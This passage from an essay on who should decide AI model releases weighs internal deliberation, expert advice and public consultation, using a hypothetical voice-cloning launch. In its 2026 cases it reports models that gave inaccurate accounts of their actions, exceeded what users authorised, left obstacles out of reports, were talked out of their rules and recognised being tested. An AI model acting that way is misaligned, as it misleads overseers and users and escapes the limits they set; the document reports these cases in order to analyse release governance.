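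Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, offer some evidence that private reflection matters more than deliberative democrats tend to assume. They studied a citizens' jury on an environmental dispute in Australia, in which a small group of members of the public heard evidence and then discussed it. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion, and Goodin and Niemeyer think a good deal of internal deliberation happened in that first phase.

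This helps Larkfield less than it might seem. The jurors were reflecting on information the organisers gave them, so the study doesn't show that they would have got far by imagination alone. It measured how much their attitudes changed, not whether they improved, and it covered one jury on one issue. The jurors were also members of the public with no product to launch. The study does suggest that informing people well may matter at least as much as getting them to talk, but that is as useful to a company planning a public consultation as to one hoping to avoid it.

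Niemeyer's later *How Deliberation Happens* gives more weight to discussion. It presents a way to measure how well citizens reason together and supports the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups. If that view is right, Larkfield's staff should at least argue with one another as well as search their consciences, though they would still be arguing only with colleagues.

### Burke's version of the argument

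The idea that people can be represented by somebody they never chose is much older than AI. Eighteenth-century defenders of the British Parliament called it virtual representation. In a 1792 letter, Edmund Burke described it as shared interests and feelings between a group and those who act for it, and he thought it could sometimes work better than actual representation. Hanna Pitkin explains in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that this seemed plausible to Burke because he thought interests such as trade or farming were objective, and that a member of parliament could discover them by careful thought. On this view, Bristol's members could speak for Birmingham, which elected nobody, because both towns lived by trade.

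Burke's virtual representation required that someone had elected a representative who shared the interests of the people without a vote. In his 1792 letter, he argued that Irish Catholics should get the vote because the Protestants who claimed to act for them did not share their interests. He had earlier mocked the claim that Parliament virtually represented the American colonists it taxed. A tax on the colonists could lower the taxes of the people who had elected Parliament, so the two groups were unlikely to share interests.

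Larkfield's staff may well meet Burke's test of sympathy on fraud, since they have elderly relatives who could be victims. But when they decide how much fraud to tolerate for the sake of a successful product, they benefit while others bear the harm, as Parliament benefited from taxes that others paid. They also fail the other part of Burke's test, because no group of pensioners has elected anyone at Larkfield.

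### What insiders may not know

A developer's staff can imagine some harms more easily than others. Larkfield's staff will probably think of a pensioner who hears a fake of her grandson's voice asking for bail money. They are less likely to think of a woman in a refuge whose violent former husband copies her sister's voice to find out where she is staying. Even well-meaning staff can overlook the second case if none of them has been in that woman's position or worked with anyone who has.

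Cooper points out that OpenAI's workforce is not and never could be as diverse as the societies that use ChatGPT. A more varied workforce would notice more, but no recruitment policy could make a few thousand employees resemble hundreds of millions of users, much less the people who don't use ChatGPT.

Even people whose job is to know what the public thinks often get it wrong. Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, cites a 2018 study by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron as evidence that politicians badly misjudge their constituents. The study compared American politicians' beliefs about local opinion with what local people thought, and found that politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were. These politicians met voters regularly and could lose their jobs by misreading them. An AI developer has weaker reasons to judge public opinion correctly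 and fewer chances to discover its mistakes.

A developer could learn what it doesn't know by asking people outside the company. Larkfield could, and should, interview fraud victims or ask a refuge to look at its plans. But it would then be relying on outside input, which imagination was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What insiders stand to gain

The argument also requires insiders to weigh other people's interests fairly against their own. Employees of AI companies often hold shares, which launches help make valuable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and days before its main rival went public. Many members of OpenAI's nonprofit board also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker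 that this made it hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

A developer's staff can be biased by self-selection as well as by money. People who think that building powerful AI is a mistake mostly don't apply for jobs building it, so a developer's staff will tend to be more hopeful about the technology than the public is. Even an honest employee with no financial motive might have this bias, because it affects which risks seem worth running.

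Some incentives favour caution. A disastrous launch can bring lawsuits, new laws and resignations, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some business by holding back models in 2026. The objection to relying on internal deliberation holds even if insiders sometimes decide against release, because affected people have no way to check whether the company weighed their interests fairly, and the insiders asking for their trust stand to gain from it.

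### Nine colleagues and one mistake

A company might answer that individual ignorance and bias should cancel out if enough people help decide. This argument usually rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has two possible answers, each person in a group is more likely than not to choose the right one, and they make their mistakes independently, then a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any single member.

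Suppose nine people at Larkfield each judge whether its safeguards will stop most fraudsters, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(9, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. A majority means five or more, and the chances for five through nine add up to about 73%. The majority is therefore right 13 percentage points more often than any one member, even though no member has learned anything new.

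Now suppose all nine rely on the same test of the safeguards, which is right 60% of the time. They will be right or wrong together, so their vote is also right 60% of the time. If they rely on the shared test for half of the questions and judge independently on the other half, their overall accuracy is about 67%, halfway between 60% and 73%.

| Number of judges, each right 60% of the time | Mistakes all independent | Mistakes shared on half of questions | Mistakes always shared |
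|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| 99 | 98% | 79% | 60% |

Adding 90 colleagues helps a lot if their mistakes are independent, but not at all if they all make the same mistakes. If they share mistakes on half of the questions, adding more colleagues can't raise the group's accuracy above 80%. And if each person is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because everyone at the company is a little too hopeful, a majority vote of nine independent judges is right only about 27% of the time, which is worse than one judge deciding alone.

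Colleagues at an AI developer are probably far from independent in their judgements. They read the same test results, talk to one another all day, and would all lose out if a release were delayed. Anthropic gave an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The company said that late in its evaluation it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how reliably it could monitor their reasoning. Any employee who trusted those evaluations would have made the same mistake, no matter how many were consulted. The company also said its judgements increasingly depended on subjective evidence, such as reports from staff who had used the model.

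A model that behaves better in tests than in use can also mislead a whole company at once, because everybody who reads the results will be too optimistic. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Outside evaluators who design their own tests are valuable partly because they are likely to make different mistakes. But the calculation applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the safeguards will stop most fraudsters. Whether Larkfield should accept the fraud that gets past them is a value judgement, and polling nine colleagues about it mainly shows what those nine value.

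### Being right and being in charge

Suppose, though, that Larkfield's staff do know everything relevant, have no bias, and correctly predict that most people would accept the launch. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that this still wouldn't give them authority, because it is a fallacy to conclude that somebody may decide for everyone from the fact that she knows best. A dentist may be right that her neighbour needs a tooth out, but she can't pull it without his consent.

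Estlund accepts that some people make better political judgements than others, but he objects to putting them in charge for that reason. He thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. Even a well-chosen group of experts might have biases that nobody has noticed. Members of the public could reasonably suspect this of people who have made careers in AI, even if the suspicion were false.

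Estlund was writing about governments, so his objection applies to a company only when its decisions seriously endanger people who haven't agreed to them, as in the argument from imposed risk.

Lafont draws on a related distinction by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, between a decision that corresponds to what people want and one that they have influenced. If Larkfield guesses correctly that 70% of the public would accept the launch, its decision corresponds to public opinion. But if half of them changed their minds the night before, the launch would still go ahead, because their opinions never had any effect on it. The argument for substitution overlooks that participation can give people some control over what happens to them, as well as inform a decision-maker about their interests. Nobody else can exercise that control for them by imagining what they would choose.

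A developer that claims most people care more about being safe than about being consulted is again guessing what the public wants. The guess may be right, and plenty of people are glad to leave aircraft design to engineers, but a public agency supervises those engineers.

### Two models withheld in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes them as a consortium of technology companies, under the name Project Glasswing. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to find and repair weaknesses, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic's staff had been using an early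 version since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review to check that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems.

According to the system card, staff specialists wrote up the evidence, colleagues commented on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on how the model changed the company's overall risk assessment. External testers, including government organisations, examined the model for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and Anthropic says it used their results. The partners received the model, but that does not mean they were consulted about it. Anthropic's account of the release decision does not mention consulting the wider public, and it says only "we decided" about who chose to restrict the model.

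Anthropic also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. It had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. The company deserves credit for being more cautious than its own rules demanded, but because no published rule determined the decision, outsiders had no rule to hold the company to.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Many people would probably agree with him. But the restriction disadvantaged some people. A volunteer who maintained widely used software outside the consortium had to wait for others to find its flaws, while large companies could start checking their own software.

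OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It also tended to exceed what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains part of that trade-off. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

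The published reasons for this decision were much less detailed than Anthropic's. Both news reports attribute the decision to internal tests, and neither mentions anyone outside OpenAI taking part. OpenAI's later explanation, that there wasn't enough time to meet its safety standards, is consistent with Jain's but doesn't specify what those standards required.

The next release shows why that matters. About seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its safety card that both models more often left out obstacles they had met when reporting on their work. They had also been easier to talk out of their rules in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in response. The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI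 had withheld, so it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 was as bad as GPT-6.1. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But honest reporting was one of the two things on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, and in November OpenAI judged a decline in one aspect of it acceptable. It may have been right. Users and bystanders had no part in deciding how much decline was acceptable, and would have found it hard to predict what OpenAI would decide.

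Caution makes a decision less dangerous to bystanders and gives them less to object to, but it doesn't give the company a mandate. Anthropic's restriction determined who could repair their systems first, and OpenAI's delay determined how long customers would wait for a more capable model. Both companies also decided when to stop being cautious. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in wide public use by June.

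### Employees who object

People within a company can disagree about releasing a model, though the discussion so far has treated "the company" as having a single view. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report, published by Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some of them thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

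Anonymous sources who agree to speak to a reporter aren't a random sample, and the report doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them. In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Dissenters of this kind can serve some of the purposes of public participation. They know about a model months before the public does, they can read the test results, and their disagreement makes it less likely that everyone will make the same mistake. Outsiders who hear that a launch is controversial inside the company learn something they would not find in a press release. If Larkfield's fraud specialist resigns the week before launch, for example, regulators and journalists know to examine the model's fraud risks.

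But speaking out can cost employees money. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, with their vested shares at stake. It dropped the practice after it became public in 2024 and caused an outcry. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These measures make it safer to object, but they don't require anyone to act on objections.

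Employees also have their own interests and blind spots. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI showed that employees can defeat a board, but they used that power to restore the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to his dismissal. Employees who want every powerful model kept in-house are also deciding for the patients who would lose out from the delay, and those patients elected neither the employees nor the executives.

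Keeping models in-house wouldn't remove the risk either, as Anthropic's reply to Axios implied. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions an approach under consideration in which companies would offer their most advanced systems only through certain business, scientific and mathematical products. It adds that researchers also see dangers in internal testing and use. Keeping models in-house would also concentrate the most capable systems in the companies that built them, so a public worried about dependence on developers might dislike it even more than a release.

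### Asking a model what the public thinks

A newer way to gauge public opinion without asking people is to simulate their answers with a language model. A developer can instruct a model to answer as a 70-year-old widow in Leeds or a lorry driver in Ohio, repeat this with thousands of invented people, and count the answers. This is quick and cheap, and unlike a survey, it doesn't require revealing an unreleased product to anyone.

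Language models can sometimes simulate members of the public surprisingly well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

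James Bisbee and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They gave ChatGPT only demographic and political descriptions of people and asked it to rate how warmly those people felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in real surveys, but the simulated answers varied less than real respondents' answers, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Slightly rewording the instructions changed the results, as did repeating the same instructions three months later.

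Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, and newer ones may well do better. But the more accurate simulation required interviewing over a thousand people for two hours each, and a company that did that could simply ask them about its model. The cheaper method is weakest where a release decision most needs it to work, because a good average is little use to Larkfield if the simulation hides the minority who would be badly hurt. Survey questions about familiar subjects are also an easier test than a question about a product nobody has seen, on which many people have no opinion until they hear the evidence.

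A developer that simulates the public with its own model has another problem, because it has trained the respondents and also wants to launch. Larkfield could try different instructions until the simulated public approved, perhaps without realising it. It could reasonably use simulations to find badly worded questions or objections that its staff had missed, as a mechanical aid to Goodin's internal deliberation. But even a perfect simulation would only predict what people think, and simulated respondents can't complain to their member of parliament if Larkfield ignores them.

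### What a company can decide alone

A developer sometimes has to act before it can consult the public. If Larkfield discovers just before a launch that its model can get past the voice checks of three large banks, it should stop the launch immediately. Nobody could assemble a representative group of citizens in time, and explaining the problem in enough detail for them to judge it might show fraudsters how to exploit it. The company also doesn't need permission to avoid endangering people.

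OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026, when internal tests left it unable to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said in September that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Anthropic made a similar decision when it held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely. In both cases, insiders had information that nobody else had, and a delay was easier to undo than an attack.

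Urgency justifies a company in acting alone only while the urgency lasts. Delaying Larkfield's launch by a weekend does the public very little harm, but a year's delay to a model that could help people with speech disabilities does them a good deal, and by then there has been plenty of time to ask them. When a company publishes its reasons, it can likewise keep the details of a security flaw secret until somebody has fixed it, but it can say at once what sort of danger it found and what would have to change before it went ahead with the release.

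Lifting the restriction is a separate decision, and the case for acting alone is weaker. When Larkfield's engineers report that they have fixed the problem with the banks, they may be the best judges of whether the fix works, though an outside tester should check. But deciding whether lifting the restriction is worth the remaining fraud is no longer urgent, and the engineers have no better claim to make that decision than the people who would be defrauded.

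## What experts can and cannot settle in a release decision

Most questions about a release are partly about facts and partly about what matters, and a company can easily mistake a good expert answer on the facts for an answer to the whole question.

### What different experts know

Larkfield could consult at least five kinds of experts. For each kind, the table gives one question about the voice model that they could reasonably answer and one that they could not.

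| Whom Larkfield might ask | A question they can answer | A question they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluators | How often do the safeguards fail when a tester tries to copy a stranger's voice? | Is that failure rate low enough to launch? |
| Specialists in the hazard, here fraud investigators | Would the model let criminals do anything they can't do already? | Should people who have lost their voices wait longer so that criminals have to wait too? |
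| Social scientists | Did earlier voice scams make older people stop answering the phone? | How much loss of trust is a useful product worth? |
| Ethicists | Do Larkfield's reasons for launching contradict its reasons for withholding an earlier model? | Which of two consistent views about risk should everyone have to live with? |
| People who know a community from inside, such as refuge workers | How might a violent former partner use a copied voice? | How often would this happen across the whole country? |

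Evaluators and hazard specialists need each other. Suppose an evaluator using Larkfield's model makes a convincing copy of a stranger's voice in 40 out of 50 attempts. A fraud investigator might know that criminals already do as well with free software, in which case the launch would add little danger. Or she might know that the free software needs a minute of clean speech, which is hard to get from most pensioners, while Larkfield's model needs only ten seconds from a voicemail greeting. The evaluator's figure is the same in both cases, so judging the added danger also requires knowing what criminals can already do. The same is true of attackers in biology and cybersecurity.

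Social scientists can study how earlier products affected work, elections or mental health, and they can run small experiments, but they cannot observe the effects of a launch that hasn't happened. Staged release produces some evidence of these effects while the developer can still change course. It helps less with slow effects, such as a gradual loss of trust in phone calls, which might take years to show up.

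Ethicists can help a developer find inconsistencies in its standards. An ethicist might notice that Larkfield tolerates a one-in-a-thousand risk to its customers but a one-in-a-hundred risk to everyone else, and ask why. But Larkfield could remove the inconsistency by accepting either less risk to everyone else or more risk to its customers, and ethicists disagree about such choices at least as much as other people do.

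A refuge worker may know things that surveys would miss, because the women in her refuge avoid strangers who ask questions. But she has met only some of the people at risk, and they haven't appointed her to speak for them. Some of her residents might want the model enough to accept the danger.

### Studying people and asking them

A social scientist who studies what people want cannot stand in for them. Suppose a survey researcher asks 2,000 adults whether they would accept 500 more frauds a year in return for a speech aid that helps 10,000 people, and 58% say no. Larkfield's staff could only have guessed that result. But one of the people who said no might have had no objection if the banks covered the losses, and the questionnaire gave him no way to say so. He could have raised this at a meeting with the company. The researcher can't accept the deal for him, because she knows only his answer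 to the question she wrote.

She might think the 58% are too cautious about the launch, and she may be right, but that is one more person's opinion, and she shouldn't present it to Larkfield as a finding.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) call for social scientists for a different purpose, to help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better and train a system on the replies. But people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and can think for only so long, and the system will learn from any poor answers they give.

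Irving and Askell discuss debate as one remedy, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the honest debater wins, because a misleading one can't rebut its points. They suspect that a good judge would get better answers with the debaters' help than alone, but that a debater could win with a bad argument by exploiting a biased judge's prejudices. They propose testing this without waiting for more capable AI, through experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. Most machine-learning researchers aren't trained to design experiments on people, so Irving and Askell want psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to join them. When they announced the paper, they added that OpenAI, where they worked, was hiring full-time social science researchers.

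Irving and Askell's "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argues for employing social scientists in research, which doesn't imply that a developer should consult them about a release. The researchers running its proposed experiments could establish that debate works perfectly and still have no view on whether anyone should release the resulting model. The paper is also mainly about aligning a system with one person's values, which it treats as already difficult, whereas a release involves conflicts between different people's interests. Members of the public, possibly tens of thousands of them, would take part in the research, but only to provide training data.

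The case for consulting social scientists on a release depends on another premise, that a launch will change how people work, vote or feel in ways that engineers predict badly. This is plausible, but it is a reason to consult people who study labour markets or mental health more than specialists in human judgement. The 2019 paper is still relevant to consulting the public, because Irving and Askell expect different ways of asking a question to bring out different biases. That applies to Larkfield's survey as much as to training data.

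### Why evidence alone does not decide

Suppose Larkfield has hired the right experts and their evidence is excellent. It still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to act on. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this step always involves values, even when a scientist takes it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
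2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We rightly ask for much better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not required more confidence.

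The same choice comes up in testing a model. If Larkfield's evaluator tries 300 times to get past the safeguards and never succeeds, she can be about 95% confident that they fail less than 1% of the time. To be equally confident that they fail less than 0.1% of the time, she needs about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. Both figures generously assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what criminals would do. She can't determine from the data which failure rate to aim for, or how confident she should be, since the 95% level is only a statistical convention.

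Inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. A defender of Jeffrey might say this reply isn't decisive, since an evaluator can report a range of probabilities wide enough that hardly anyone would dispute it.

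 But a range of 0.1% to 2% may also be too wide to help Larkfield decide.

Heather Douglas gives a stronger answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She points out that scientists also risk error much earlier, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes another of her cases, in which experts disagreed about whether tissue samples from rats were cancerous. How they classified the doubtful samples affected how dangerous dioxin appeared to be, before anyone calculated a probability.

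Larkfield's evaluator has doubtful samples too. Suppose she makes 400 attempts to copy a voice without permission. Four produce excellent copies, and another twelve produce rough ones that might fool someone who is inattentive or hard of hearing. If she counts only the excellent copies, the safeguards fail 1% of the time. If she counts the rough ones as well, they fail 4% of the time. Someone worried about pensioners would include the rough copies, while someone worried about delaying a speech aid might leave them out. If the chief executive sees only the final percentage, she won't know that anyone made this choice.

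The objections to Rudner are stronger for basic science than for release decisions. Jeffrey argued partly that a physicist can't adjust her standards to every future use of a general law, but an evaluator testing a model before launch knows what decision depends on her results. Isaac Levi argued that scientists can follow their profession's standards of evidence without making new value judgements. The profession still has to choose those standards, though, and AI companies are only now setting up a body to write theirs.

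Douglas later argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. An evaluator may demand more tests because fraud is cruel, but she can't treat that cruelty as evidence that the safeguards fail. The distinction can be hard to apply if she picks a method because it tends to give cautious results. Publishing the figures under both ways of counting would let readers see how much the choice affects them.

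### Measured risk and acceptable risk

A simple calculation shows how experts can agree on the risk and disagree on the release. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if no harm occurs and a loss *H* if harm does occur, and that withholding it brings neither. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected value of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. This is above zero only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

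If the benefit *B* is 1 and the loss *H* is 99, release is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 1%. If *H* is 999, the limit is 0.1%. Suppose every expert Larkfield consults puts the probability at 0.5%. Those who set *H* at 99 will favour release and those who set it at 999 will oppose it, although neither group has made a mistake about the evidence.

The 0.5% is the estimated risk, while the limit is the acceptable risk, which depends on how people value what they might gain and lose. Experts can supply part of *H*, such as how many people would lose money and how much, but they can't measure how bad it is for a widow to lose her savings compared with how good it is for a man with throat cancer to speak to his children in his own voice. Even the rule of maximising expected value is disputable, since some people would give a catastrophe extra weight however unlikely it was.

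Better evidence can still resolve the disagreement. If new tests put the probability of harm at 0.05%, both groups will favour release, and at 2% both will oppose it. Their difference in values affects the decision only when the probability is between 0.1% and 1%. Experts can also find a better option than the two on offer. For example, a six-month delay might lose a tenth of the benefit but allow a repair that cuts the probability of harm to 0.05%.

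| Loss if harm occurs (*H*) | Highest acceptable probability for release now | Expected value of release now, at 0.5% | Expected value of release after the repair, at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| 999 | 0.1% | −4.00 | +0.40 |

Both groups now prefer to wait, though they still disagree about how bad the harm would be. An engineer who finds such a repair may do more to resolve the release decision than anyone who tries to settle the value of *H*. But repairs don't always exist, and patients have to wait while a developer looks for one.

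The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Suppose Larkfield's customers receive all the benefit and pensioners who never use the model bear all the loss. With *H* at 99 and the probability at 0.5%, the launch is worth +0.995 to the customers and −0.495 to the pensioners. The total is positive, so the formula supports release. For the pensioners alone, however, *B* is zero, so the limit on acceptable risk is also zero.

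Economists sometimes say that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Larkfield's launch would pass, because its customers would gain enough to compensate the losers, but the test doesn't require them to pay anything, so a pensioner who loses might get nothing. She might accept a launch with a real compensation fund. But giving a veto to everyone who only stands to lose would be too strict, because almost any new technology puts some people in that position. An economist can work out who gains and loses under each arrangement, but not which arrangement is fair.

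### Advice on values and mistakes about facts

Experts can still advise on values. A fraud investigator who has spent twenty years with victims may understand better than most people how a theft affects someone's life, so Larkfield should ask her. But she should say which parts of her advice are estimates of risk and which are value judgements. If she tells the company that she puts the risk at 0.5% and would not launch, because she thinks the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good, someone else can accept her estimate and question her weighting. If she says only that the model is "unsafe", nobody can tell her estimate from her weighting. Rudner wanted the same from scientists. He thought they would be more objective if they were precise about their value judgements instead of pretending to make none.

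Words such as "unsafe" cause trouble because they both describe and judge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the phrase "dangerous technology". OpenAI's "High" level also does both. A biologist can estimate how much a model would increase the risk of an attack, but someone has to decide how large an increase counts as significant.

A popular solution is to divide the work. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public set the values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. The Commons committee's plan is similar but gives the public's role to ministers. Both are better than leaving everything to experts, but Douglas's argument shows that neither can fully separate value judgments from expert work. Ministers might set a limit of 2% on failures and never learn that Larkfield's evaluator could have reported either 1% or 4%, depending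 on what counted as a failure. Whoever sets the limit also needs some say in that definition.

The public's judgements of risk can also rest on factual mistakes. If a man opposes the launch because he wrongly thinks the model will record all his phone calls, Larkfield should correct him before counting his objection. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which few Americans could identify AI in everyday situations, and studies in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

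But ignorance explains only part of the disagreement. Another study in their review found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. A nanotechnology study compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts and found that the two groups' views of risk differed because of their values as well as their knowledge. Correcting the man's mistake about his phone calls might therefore win him over or give him a better reason to object.

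### How AI experts and the public differ

If experts broadly shared the public's outlook, a company might be able to consult them instead of the public. The best direct comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study. The researchers surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, between August and October of that year, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom they found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

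| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
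| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

Experts and the public were much closer on control and misinformation than on whether AI would do good. Majorities of both also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

The public sample was weighted to match the country's population, but nobody has reliable figures for the population of AI experts, so the expert figures in the second column describe only those who replied. Among these experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. A developer could therefore get quite different advice from two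 panels of equally qualified people.

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI making medical diagnoses or deciding legal cases. Each person rated a random 15. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging how good or bad a development was overall, as though *H* in the calculation above were smaller. So even if Larkfield persuaded both groups to accept the same estimates of risk and benefit, they might still disagree about launching.

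More recent surveys show a similar pattern, though they cover different questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Elon University in which 48% of American adults and 30% of experts expected AI to harm people's decision-making by 2035. The shares expecting harm to mental well-being were close, at 55% of adults and 53% of experts. The same report covers a forecasting panel on which experts consistently expected faster progress than the public did. Some of the public's doubts about AI's benefits may therefore come from expecting slower progress, a factual disagreement that will be resolved as AI develops.

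Public opinion has also changed since Pew's fieldwork. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' attitudes changed most. Gallup surveyed only the public, so its results don't show whether the gap between the public and experts has grown or experts have become more worried too. Some experts seem to have become more worried, since employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their companies could no longer release their strongest models safely.

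These gaps make it risky to treat a panel of experts as a small version of society. If Larkfield picked ten of Pew's experts at random, it could expect one or two to be more concerned than excited about AI, and there would be about a one-in-five chance of getting none. Among ten randomly chosen adults, it could expect five, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in a thousand. The gaps don't show which group is right. The experts may see benefits that the public has missed, or they may view AI too favorably because it pays their salaries.

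Larkfield could try to correct for this by choosing experts whose views matched the public's, but it would first have to ask the public. Once it had the answers, it would still need the experts to estimate the risk, but not to judge how much risk society should bear.

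## What happened when developers consulted social scientists and other experts

Experts who are asked about a release can have very little influence on it or a great deal. A simple scale has five steps:

1. The developer informs the experts of its decision.
2. It asks for their advice, which it may ignore.
3. It changes the model, the safeguards or the terms of release because of what they said.
4. It delays the release because of what they said.
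5. It has given them a veto.

The third and fourth steps are hard to establish because they are claims about cause. Suppose a fraud investigator urges Larkfield to wait, and Larkfield postpones its launch by a month. If the engineers were already running a month late, she gave advice but did not cause the delay. Outsiders rarely know the engineers' schedule, so they can usually say only which step the public evidence supports.

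### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

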